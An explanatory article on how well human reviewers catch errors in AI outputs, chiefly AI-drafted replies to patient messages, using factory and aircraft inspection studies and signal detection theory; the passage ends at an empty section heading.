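# Human review of AI outputs: when reviewers catch errors, and when they only take responsibility for them

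## What human review of AI outputs is for

In human review of an AI output, a person examines the output before anyone uses it and can accept, correct or reject it. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. The reviewer may find errors, and the reviewer's approval may settle who has to answer for the output, but either can happen without the other.

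### One reply, from draft to release

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of review for 16 weeks in 2024 at a large Dutch academic hospital. When a patient writes to a doctor through the hospital's online portal, a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classifies the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The software combines the fixed instructions for that category with the message and selected items from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, medication list and coming appointments. GPT-4 then writes a draft from this material. The doctor sees the message and the draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software requires her to review the draft before she can send it to the patient.

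In one example from the study, a patient who had had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, since the virus can stay in the stool that long. The doctor saw that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which looks for inflammation in the gut. She advised waiting four weeks and added what could follow if the result was high.

The study measured how often doctors used the drafts, how many of the words they kept and how long the work took, so it can't show whether a draft was wrong or only less good than what the doctor wrote. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, and kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those. According to the abstract, the results imply safe use, but counts of kept words can't support that conclusion. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World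 Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that light editing may mean the model was accurate or the reviewer did not check carefully.

### Counting errors

Four terms help distinguish these possibilities. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong when they reach the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects (researchers often call this the hit rate). The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. An escape is a wrong output that passes review and goes into use.

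Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 drafts and 50 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer who catches 40 of them has a catch rate of 80%, and 10 escape. If she also needlessly rewrites 19 of the 950 correct drafts, her false alarm rate is 2%. In general:

escapes per output reviewed = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a second clinic has a better model, with a 1% error rate, and a reviewer who approves every draft unread. She catches no errors, so 10 out of 1,000 drafts go out with errors, as at the first clinic. A manager who counts only patient complaints cannot tell the two reviewers apart.

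The false alarm rate matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the human abstractors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat reviewing as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to step in. On this view, a high catch rate by itself is weak evidence of good reviewing, because someone who rejects every draft catches every error.

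AI models make errors in patient messaging. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a test of six language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real anonymised messages. The models introduced errors and over-diagnosed so much that some participating physicians did not want to use them. Newer models have since replaced these, so the study does not show the current error rate, but it is a reason to measure the rate for whatever model is in use.

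### Two jobs

Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body must answer for an output and can face consequences for it. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* lists what answering involves: explaining decisions, responding to failures, investigating incidents, notifying the people affected and providing remedy. None of this requires a reviewer to have caught the error, and almost all of it happens after an error has got past review.

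Specialists in oversight name the two aims separately. In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg puts risk mitigation and accountability side by side in a longer list of objectives. Advice to hospitals shows the same split. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* passes on recommendations from researchers who interviewed 40 patients: hospitals should require human review and have software block unreviewed drafts, and they should also establish who is responsible for the content. (Software can block a draft that nobody has opened. A draft that the doctor opened and did not read is a harder case.)

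The four combinations look like this in the patient-message setting. The examples are invented.

| | Someone must answer for the reply | Nobody must answer for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches most errors | Both: a doctor checks each draft against the record, corrects a wrong dose and sends the reply under her own name. | Detection only: a pool of anonymous checkers removes most bad drafts, and no record links any reply to a person or a responsible body. |
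| The reviewer catches few errors or none | Accountability only: a doctor approves drafts unread between appointments, and her name stands under every one. | Neither: staff click drafts through unread from a shared login, and the clinic and the software vendor each disclaim the content. |

From outside, the accountability-only cell is hard to distinguish from the one above it, because the patient sees the same name under the reply and the hospital's log records the same click. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create this illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. Detection without accountability is valuable because fewer patients get wrong advice, but those who do have no one to turn to. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the legitimacy of clinical AI, argues that patients should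 be able to find out who answers for a decision, have a person reconsider it, and obtain a correction or remedy.

The two jobs also affect each other. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a reviewer who feels accountable may pay closer attention, but may also let a doubtful output stand if overriding it means filing a report and she expects to have no good explanation to put in it. Both conjectures are plausible, but the paper does not test them.

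### Every output, a sample, or the running system

Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish several oversight arrangements, not all of which involve checking each output. In human-in-the-loop use, a staff member examines the output and decides whether and how to use it. In human-on-the-loop use, the AI system acts first, and staff later examine cases that the system flagged or someone sampled. In automated use, the system does the initial work alone and hands over only cases that meet set criteria, while staff monitor outcomes and the safety record.

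Human review serves different purposes depending on when it happens. Reviewing every output before use can stop individual wrong outputs. Examining a sample afterwards can show that the error rate has risen, but by then the outputs in the sample have already been used. Monitoring the running system can reveal slow changes, such as a model performing worse as its inputs change, and lead to retraining or withdrawal.

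The case for lighter forms of review is mostly that they save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports on AI-drafted replies at Columbia University Irving Medical Center. Use of the tool was associated with 29.5% shorter response times, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after its introduction. The researchers attributed the increase partly to the need to review and possibly correct each draft. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, would keep a human in the loop for approving reimbursements but accept periodic checks for a chatbot that only tells customers where to find a form.

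Review of every output is where the two jobs are easiest to confuse, because a single act of approval is supposed to do both.

### What a reviewer needs

As a matter of common sense, a reviewer should know the subject, see the full context of the case and concentrate on the work. Two published lists of conditions include these requirements and add others.

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to reduce it.

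- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer fails this test, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores her objections by default.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. She does not need perfect knowledge.
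- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter whose task is to hire the strongest candidates may be a poor guard against unfair rankings if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

The first three, they argue, are together what makes a person morally responsible, which gives them the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". This has an awkward consequence for the accountability-only cell of the table. If a doctor had no real means of spotting or stopping a bad reply, then on this account she is not morally responsible for it, even though her employer may have arranged matters so that she is the one who answers. (Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their definition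 as a legal one.)

The second list comes from a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, a collaboration between Duke Health in the United States and Erasmus MC in the Netherlands. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute it, and be able in practice to step in. According to the commentary, institutions must design these conditions into the workplace rather than rely on individual vigilance.

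Domain knowledge and full context both fall under epistemic access. The commentary's requirement, knowledge of the AI system itself, is narrower and easier to overlook. A doctor who knows norovirus well may still not know which parts of the record the model received. The review article *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* covers context more clearly, since it requires that the clinician be able to inspect the underlying clinical information.

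Sustained engagement corresponds to self-control and fitting intentions in the first list, and most closely to time in the second. Sterz and colleagues treat time as an outside pressure on their conditions, but the commentary seems right to make it a condition itself. Tim Burdick, the Dartmouth physician behind the test of six models, told Connecticut Public that messages can add up to roughly 500 a week. When doctors at the Dutch hospital made real use of a draft, the median time from last opening the message to sending the reply was 153 seconds. At that pace, 500 messages would take about 21 hours, on top of a full week of appointments.

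What both lists add to common sense is the power to reject. A reviewer can have the knowledge, the context and the concentration to see that a draft is wrong, and still release it. The definition of the catch rate already allows for this, since it counts only the errors that she rejects or corrects:

catch rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors acted on

A reviewer who notices 80% of the errors and acts on half of those has a catch rate of 40%. Training in spotting errors can raise that rate to at most 50%.

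The commentary usefully splits this power into authority and practical ability. A doctor may have every right to overrule the system but only seconds to do it, or she may have no other way to get the work done if she rejects the output. The lack of an alternative is presumably why the gastroenterology review also recommends that clinicians be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. Incentives can also weaken this power, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The Dutch hospital made rejection easy. Its software offered a blank reply beside every draft, and doctors chose it 42% of the time. The median blank reply took 157 seconds, only 4 more than a reply that made real use of the draft.

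Neither list specifies how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because the answer depends on the setting. So a hospital could tick every item and still not know whether its doctors catch 20% or 90% of errors.

### Why factories are a useful comparison

High-stakes manufacturing has used the same arrangement for much longer. A process turns out mostly good items, an inspector examines them before release, and some faulty ones get through. Researchers have measured inspectors' performance for about a century, and factories have developed ways to depend on inspectors less. Others have drawn similar connections. BMJ Future Health describes clinician review as an approach borrowed from engineering, Gaube and colleagues count industrial production among the fields where decades of research on people and automation have raised similar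 questions, and a working group in Langer and colleagues' seminar called the human side of AI oversight "old human factors wine in a new bottle". It is usually easier to check whether a reviewer was right in a factory than in a hospital, because a machined part comes with a drawing and tolerances and can be measured again. Two competent doctors might disagree about whether the norovirus reply contained an error. Catch rates from factories therefore apply best to AI outputs with a definite right answer, such as a dose or a date, and less well to clinical judgement.

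## What factory inspectors catch and what gets past them

An inspector can miss a faulty part because she never looks at the flaw, or because she looks at it and decides that it is acceptable. Much research on factory inspection starts from this distinction, because the two kinds of miss need different remedies.

### Search and decision

During the search, the inspector's eyes jump from point to point over the part and take in a small area at each stop. The search ends when she sees something suspicious or judges that more looking is not worth the time. Researchers call the suspicious thing an indication. It may be a crack, or only a scratch that looks like one. In the decision, she compares the indication with the standard for a defect and accepts or rejects the part. She catches a flaw only if both steps succeed:

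catch rate = chance that the search finds the flaw × chance that she rejects the part once she has found it

False alarms have the same structure:

false alarm rate = chance that something on a good part draws her attention × chance that she then rejects the part

Colin Drury, an industrial engineer at the University at Buffalo, combined the two steps in a model in 1975, using visual search theory for the first and signal detection theory (explained below) for the second. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports that, across 11 data sets, the fit between the model and later results was above r = 0.8 for both hits and false alarms in all but one case. The paper also mentions that too little time leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms, which the model can explain. A longer search turns up more flaws but also more harmless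 marks, which the inspector may mistake for defects.

### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

One experiment measured the two steps separately. In early 1995, twelve working inspectors from four US airlines each spent two days in a hangar in Albuquerque, checking a retired Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. The US Federal Aviation Administration published the results in its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996).

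The panels imitated a joint where two sheets of aircraft skin overlap under a row of rivets. They contained 117 cracks of known length that ran out from beneath the rivet heads. The inspectors found between 22 and 77 of them, or 46% on average, and wrongly marked between 2 and 40 of the 382 places where there was no crack. (The average is slightly unfair to one inspector, who marked rivets and mostly did not count the cracks at each.)

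To find out why the inspectors missed so many flawed rivets, the researchers reviewed the videotapes rivet by rivet. If an inspector paused and moved his head or flashlight for another view, they assumed he had seen something and was deciding about it. The eleven inspectors with usable tapes located only 44% to 69% of the flawed rivets, but six of them rejected at least 93% of the ones they located. Most of them therefore missed flaws mainly during the search.

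Inspector 2 was the exception. He located 49% of the flawed rivets in the panels, about as many as other inspectors did, but he rejected fewer than half of those he located, so he caught only about a fifth overall. On the aircraft itself, he found all but one of the 13 flaws that the researchers classed as easy to detect. According to the FAA report, he did worse on the panels because the cracks did not look the way he expected. Training him to search would have helped little on the panels, but showing him examples of the cracks might have helped a lot.

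Inspectors can also stop searching too early. One frame on the aircraft had broken in two, and all twelve inspectors reported it, but only three reported a clearly visible three-quarter-inch crack about five inches above the break. At least one inspector moved on deliberately because he expected mechanics to repair the whole frame. The researchers could not tell whether the others had failed to look, failed to see the crack or not bothered to report it. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* (2021), an eye-tracking study of aircraft engine blade inspection, describes a similar case. An inspector and an engineer both found the larger of two defects on a blade. The inspector then moved on to the next blade, while the engineer kept looking and found the second defect.

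An inspector can stop at the first defect without harm if that defect means the whole item is rejected. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in an AI draft and rewrites it from scratch also removes any other errors. If she only corrects the dose, she needs to read the rest of the draft before sending it.

An inspector can also miss a defect by looking too hard in one place. The monitors watched one man fetch a magnifying glass to search a spot where he knew from experience that a crack should be. He missed a visible crack, an inch and a half long, three inches above that spot.

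Better equipment did not help much with the search in the one test the researchers ran. They gave 24 aircraft technicians flashlights with ordinary lenses and with lenses that spread the light more evenly, and had them look for cracks in most of the same panels under dim and bright hangar lighting. Neither change made a statistically significant difference. Technicians with better peripheral vision found more cracks (a correlation of 0.61), which fits the idea that search limited performance. The relation was less clear among the twelve airline inspectors, and on one task it was reversed.

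In that task, eleven inspectors checked 98 tie-clips, which are small fittings in the upper fuselage. An electrical test had confirmed cracks in 24 of them. Each inspector found between 12 and 21 of the 24, or 70% on average, and they made false calls on 4% of the others. Doing well on the panels did not predict doing well on the tie-clips. A catch rate therefore describes a person on a particular task, so a hospital that measured how well its doctors catch medication errors would still not know how well they catch wrong appointment dates.

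Many of the cracks were smaller than those manufacturers and airlines rely on inspectors to see when they schedule inspections, so these figures do not mean that airliners fly with half of their dangerous cracks undiscovered. The false calls also make needless alarms look more disruptive than they are, because the inspectors were often only asking for a follow-up test with instruments.

### The general record

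According to See and colleagues, most inspection tasks are complex and typically have error rates of 20% to 30%, where an error is a mistake by the inspector, not a faulty item. The lowest rate they give, about one error in 1,000, applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Misses tend to be much more frequent than false alarms.

Estimates for particular kinds of work fall within or below the same range. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (2021) estimates that a person can identify 50% to 80% of defective machined products, even when every item is inspected, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training that many manufacturers do not provide. See and colleagues cite a detection rate of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, which makes surface cracks visible. In 2026, R&D World quoted Jesse Adamczyk,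 a process engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, as saying that manual visual inspection in industry is roughly 80% effective.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because See and colleagues take the 20% to 30% range from a 1975 work, and later estimates may partly repeat it. The range works best as a rule of thumb for what to expect before anyone has measured. It still counts against assuming that a reviewer catches nearly everything. According to See and colleagues, engineers often assume this when they write the inspection procedure for their own product.

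### Nuclear weapons parts

Sandia National Laboratories tested how well inspectors find defects in nuclear weapon parts for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the weapons. Eighty-two inspectors from the US weapons laboratories and plants examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. Judi See (2015) reported the results in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*.

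In the study described in See's presentation *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), inspectors examined small foil tabs from components that matter for both detonation and safety. Possible defects included creases, tears, fingerprints and misplaced foil. Some required a judgement of degree, such as whether a fold in the foil was small enough to be acceptable. The inspectors had to have done such work routinely for at least a year, and they trained until they reached 90% accuracy. Each then inspected 100 tabs, decided whether each tab was defective, named the defects and rated their own confidence. Afterwards, they inspected 40 tabs about which an earlier inspector had felt low or medium confidence.

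In the published results, the inspectors correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones. They did worse on both counts than in training, where they had reached 90% accuracy. See compares the 85% with an industry average of 80% and concludes that it was "not vastly superior". The 85% also came with an unusually high rate of false alarms, which are normally less frequent than misses in visual inspection.

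The second round tested whether a factory could raise overall accuracy by sending only the items an inspector was unsure about to a second person, which would save the cost of inspecting everything twice. See found that this was neither effective nor efficient. One likely difficulty is that the second person never sees the mistakes the first inspector made with confidence.

The inspectors also rated the work as demanding, mostly in mental effort, so it is hard to argue that they did poorly because they found the task trivial and stopped trying.

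### Sensitivity and threshold

The 85% could mean that these inspectors were good at telling defective parts from sound ones, or that they were quick to reject any part. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities.

The theory assumes that each part gives the inspector an impression of how defective it is. Defective parts look worse on average, but impressions vary, so some good parts look worse than some defective ones. Plotted separately, the impressions from good parts and from defective parts form two overlapping bell curves. The inspector rejects a part when her impression of it passes a certain threshold.

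Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero the curves coincide and she is guessing. The threshold, written c, is the point where she starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. In the form used here, a negative c means that she leans towards rejecting and a positive c that she leans towards accepting. If both curves are normal and have the same spread, both quantities follow from the two rates:

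d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. For the Sandia inspectors, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.35) is −0.385. This gives a d′ of about 1.42 and a c of about −0.33. (A d′ worked out from pooled rates tends to be a little lower than the average of the individual inspectors' values.)

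These inspectors therefore leaned towards rejection. With the same ability to tell good parts from bad, they could have produced quite different results by moving the threshold:

| Where the threshold sits (d′ = 1.42 throughout) | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough to catch 95% of defects | −0.93 | 95% | 59% |
| Where the Sandia inspectors had it | −0.33 | 85% | 35% |
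| Neutral | 0 | 76% | 24% |
| High enough to hold false alarms to 3% | 1.17 | 32% | 3% |

A manager who orders these inspectors to be stricter will get the results in the top row, and one who complains about waste will get those in the bottom row. Improving both rates at once requires raising d′ through better training, better information or an easier comparison.

Among the airline inspectors, Inspector 6 found 73 cracks on the test panels with 40 false calls, and Inspector 2 found 22 with 3 false calls. The same calculation gives them almost equal d′ values, 1.57 and 1.53. They differed almost entirely in their thresholds, which were 0.47 for Inspector 6 and 1.65 for Inspector 2. The videotapes fit this reading, because in the analysed footage Inspector 6 rejected every rivet that caught his eye, cracked or sound. Inspector 7 found 69 cracks, which would rank him below Inspector 6 on cracks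 found alone, but he made only 2 false calls. His d′ was about 2.8, a rough figure because it rests on so few false calls.

These formulas count a flaw the inspector never looked at as one she looked at and accepted. A poor search therefore lowers the inspection's overall d′, even if the inspector perfectly judges everything she sees. This is a reason to keep search as a separate step, as Drury's model does.

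Where the threshold ought to be depends on what the two mistakes cost. Suppose that a share p of the parts is defective. The inspector keeps the expected cost lowest if she rejects a part whenever

(how many times likelier her impression is if the part is defective than if it is good) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of an escape)

At the Sandia threshold the left side equals e^(c × d′), or about 0.63. If 5% of parts are defective, that threshold is right when missing a defective part is about 30 times as bad as scrapping a good one. If 0.1% are defective, missing one has to be about 1,600 times as bad. Even the second ratio may be reasonable for a part that matters for detonation, but it is harder to defend for a draft reply about clinic opening hours.

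### The same reviewer with common and rare errors

Suppose a reviewer of AI outputs performs at the Sandia rates, catching 85% of errors and wrongly rejecting 35% of correct outputs. She reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. On average, she catches 42.5 of the wrong outputs and accepts the other 7.5. She also rejects 332.5 of the 950 correct outputs and accepts 617.5. She therefore accepts 625 outputs in total, of which 1.2% are wrong.

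With p for the error rate, H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

This figure matters most to whoever uses the outputs. Review has cut it from 5% to 1.2%, but only 11% of her rejections were right. The wrong rejections would mean scrap in a factory and mostly needless rewriting in a clinic. If each rewrite took 157 seconds, as a blank reply did at the Dutch hospital, 332.5 of them would take more than 14 hours.

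The second column shows what happens when the model improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong and the reviewer's two rates stay the same. It uses 100,000 outputs so that the error counts don't fall below one.

| | 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong | 100,000 outputs, 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 42.5 | 85 |
| Wrong outputs that escape | 7.5 | 15 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 332.5 | 34,965 |
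| Correct outputs accepted | 617.5 | 64,935 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.023% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 11% | 0.24% |

The accepted outputs are much better than before, but most of the improvement comes from the model. Review still cuts the share of wrong outputs to a little under a quarter of what it was, as it did when 5% of them were wrong. But the reviewer now rejects about 411 correct outputs for every error she catches, up from about 8.

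A stricter definition of an error, or a more tolerant reviewer, would reduce false alarms, but the rate would have to fall very far before most rejections were correct. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would reject about 100 correct outputs along with the 85 wrong ones she catches, and one mistake in 1,000 is roughly the best that people manage in very simple inspection tasks. The 85% catch rate is also probably too high, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Drury writes in his part of the paper by See and colleagues that at defect rates of around one in a million, human detection becomes ineffective, and factories instead watch the production process for early signs of trouble.

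### Applying this to AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that overseers must reliably detect both inaccurate and unfair outputs and intervene effectively. They propose using signal detection theory to describe an overseer's sensitivity and bias.

The proposal is attractive because a hospital whose doctors let too many bad drafts through needs to know whether they can't tell bad drafts from good ones or accept drafts too readily. Overall accuracy and the rate of agreement with the AI don't distinguish between these problems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on human-AI interaction, where such measures are common, and notes that signal detection theory has only recently come into use for human oversight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that check other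 models' recommendations. It points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because the overseer has become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because it has become more suspicious, and that the two call for opposite changes in design.

Anyone comparing results across these studies has to check what counts as the signal in each, because that determines what a negative c means. *Beyond Accuracy* treats the error as the signal, so a negative c means a tendency to reject, as it does for the Sandia inspectors. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the signal is correct advice, so a negative c means a tendency to accept what the AI suggests.

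Applying the theory also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Unfairness is hard to identify this way, because a single hiring recommendation may look acceptable by itself and still be part of an unfair pattern. Reviewers who judge outputs individually could therefore score well on sensitivity while missing the unfairness entirely.

A doctor may recognise an error but not intervene because she has no time to rewrite the draft. The hospital's log then shows an acceptance. A d′ and c calculated from many such entries will make her threshold look lenient, and the hospital may send her for training instead of giving her more time.

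## What the reviewer has to know and see

A reviewer who can't tell good drafts from bad ones may lack domain knowledge or context. Domain knowledge lets her recognise that a statement is wrong. Context is the record, source document or set of facts that makes it wrong in this case. The Dutch doctor who corrected the norovirus draft needed the record to see that the patient's sample was for a calprotectin test, and she needed to know what that test is for to recognise that the draft was wrong.

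The remedies differ too. A hospital can train a reviewer or choose a more expert one, but if a mistake can be found only by checking the record, the reviewer also needs to see the record. Showing it to her won't help if she doesn't understand it.

### What exposes an error

Errors vary in how much knowledge and context a reviewer needs to see them. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared dictated medical notes with careful transcripts of the recordings. Its examples of the software's errors cover this whole range.

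| What exposes the error | Example from Zhou and colleagues | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output itself | "Serial high resolution anoscopy" became "cereal high resolution anoscopy". | To read the sentence |
| General expertise | Rapamune, 4 mg daily, became verapamil, 4 mg daily. | To know that doses of verapamil are normally far larger |
| The source document | A patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation became one who "did agree". | The recording, or a good memory of the conversation |
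| Knowledge of what was left out | A list of four allergies became "Yellow dye". | The full list, and a reason to look for it |

Some errors can be found from the output alone but aren't obvious. If a long summary gives the patient's age as 17 on the first page and 70 on the third, the reviewer has to remember the first age when she reads the second. She doesn't need training or another document to catch the error, though, and software can do much of this checking.

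An expert reviewer can spot statements that would be wrong, or very unlikely, for any patient. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, describes an orthodontic instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one system recorded as ten minutes. An orthodontist would question that, but the patient might follow it.

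Expertise gives little protection against errors that only the source can expose. If a draft says a patient agreed with a recommendation when the patient actually disagreed, it will look normal even to an expert doctor, because patients do both. An invented court citation can also look normal until someone searches for the case. The reviewer therefore needs to see the source itself, because a summary of it written by the same model may repeat the draft's mistake.

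### Why omissions are hardest

A reviewer can find false statements by checking each statement in the draft against the record. Omissions don't appear in the draft, so to find them she has to go through the record and judge whether each item belongs in the draft. If a draft contains ten statements and the record has 300 entries, checking the statements takes ten look-ups, and checking for omissions takes 300 judgements. She needs the record to know what was available and expertise to know what mattered. Even the full record is not enough if the draft should have included a question about a symptom the patient never mentioned.

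In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a doctor dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left an ordinary-looking prescription with a different meaning. Neither the transcriptionist who corrected the text nor the doctor who signed the note restored the words.

According to O'Kane and colleagues, most errors in notes written by language models are omissions. In the figures they cite, 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content, and 3.45% of transcript sentences contained information that the notes left out. Raters classed 44% of the inventions but only 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a diagnosis or treatment. That works out at about 6.5 major inventions per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 major omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Since a transcript is usually longer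 than the note, a typical consultation probably produces more major omissions than inventions.

The same review reports that clinicians leave out more than the AI does. This favours the software, but it also suggests a limit on review, because a doctor is unlikely to notice the omission of something she would have left out herself.

A checklist might help reviewers notice what is missing, but having one doesn't ensure that they do. Medical journals have for years had lists of what a clinical trial report must contain, yet *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a list probably have little or no effect on how completely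 authors report their work. That finding rests on two studies with 421 manuscripts and covers only reminders, so a form that reviewers must fill in item by item could do better.

A Dartmouth team drew on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors to test how six language models draft replies to patients. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would have spent writing the replies themselves. This is plausible because a doctor has to go back to the record to supply the missing context, and reading the record is a large part of the work the draft was supposed to save.

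### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch false statements and omissions in AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area took part, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

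Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelt the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

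Those last figures mean that seven to nine physicians left each faulty draft untouched. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft changed something and still left the error in. This matters for hospitals that treat editing as a sign of careful review, because a doctor can improve the greeting and leave a wrong diagnosis in place. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit AI drafts before sending them, but those edits alone don't show that the clinicians caught the errors.

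The doctors probably had the knowledge and context to catch most of the errors they missed. Catching the vaccination error required up-to-date knowledge, but primary care doctors learn to recognise blood clots and ketoacidosis, and Medical Economics describes the child's symptoms as textbook signs. Biro and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the doctors relied too heavily on drafts that were mostly fine.

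The test was small and involved no real patients, so physicians may have been less careful than at work. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made errors easier to find than in a clinic where they are rare. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. Their impressions were a poor guide, as 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% said that the drafts were safe to use.

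### Context without knowledge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) gave reviewers the complete source and had them form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

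The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that they had planted errors. They then kept 26 of the 34 planted errors, discarding those that required knowledge from outside the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct AI scores. By the formulas used for the Sandia inspectors, this gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which means the experts leaned heavily towards accepting the AI's scores. With the same sensitivity and the Sandia inspectors' false alarm rate of 35%, they would have caught about 77% of the errors. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

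Some of these misses may be differences of opinion. When the experts scored the videos independently, their agreement was only moderate (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were correct. An error that is less open to opinion, such as a wrong dose, would make a cleaner test.

Dong and colleagues also report that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Unlike the doctor who notices a mistake and sends the draft anyway, these experts were often right to change nothing. An expert who gave a video a 4 and thinks the AI's 2 is wrong should keep her 4. The experiment therefore measures whether experts notice errors, but not whether they would have stopped a wrong score from going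 into use.

Reviewers who have the full context can still miss an error if they don't know the subject well enough to recognize it. In one real example, the narrator of a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replication happens in prophase I, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

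### Knowledge without full context

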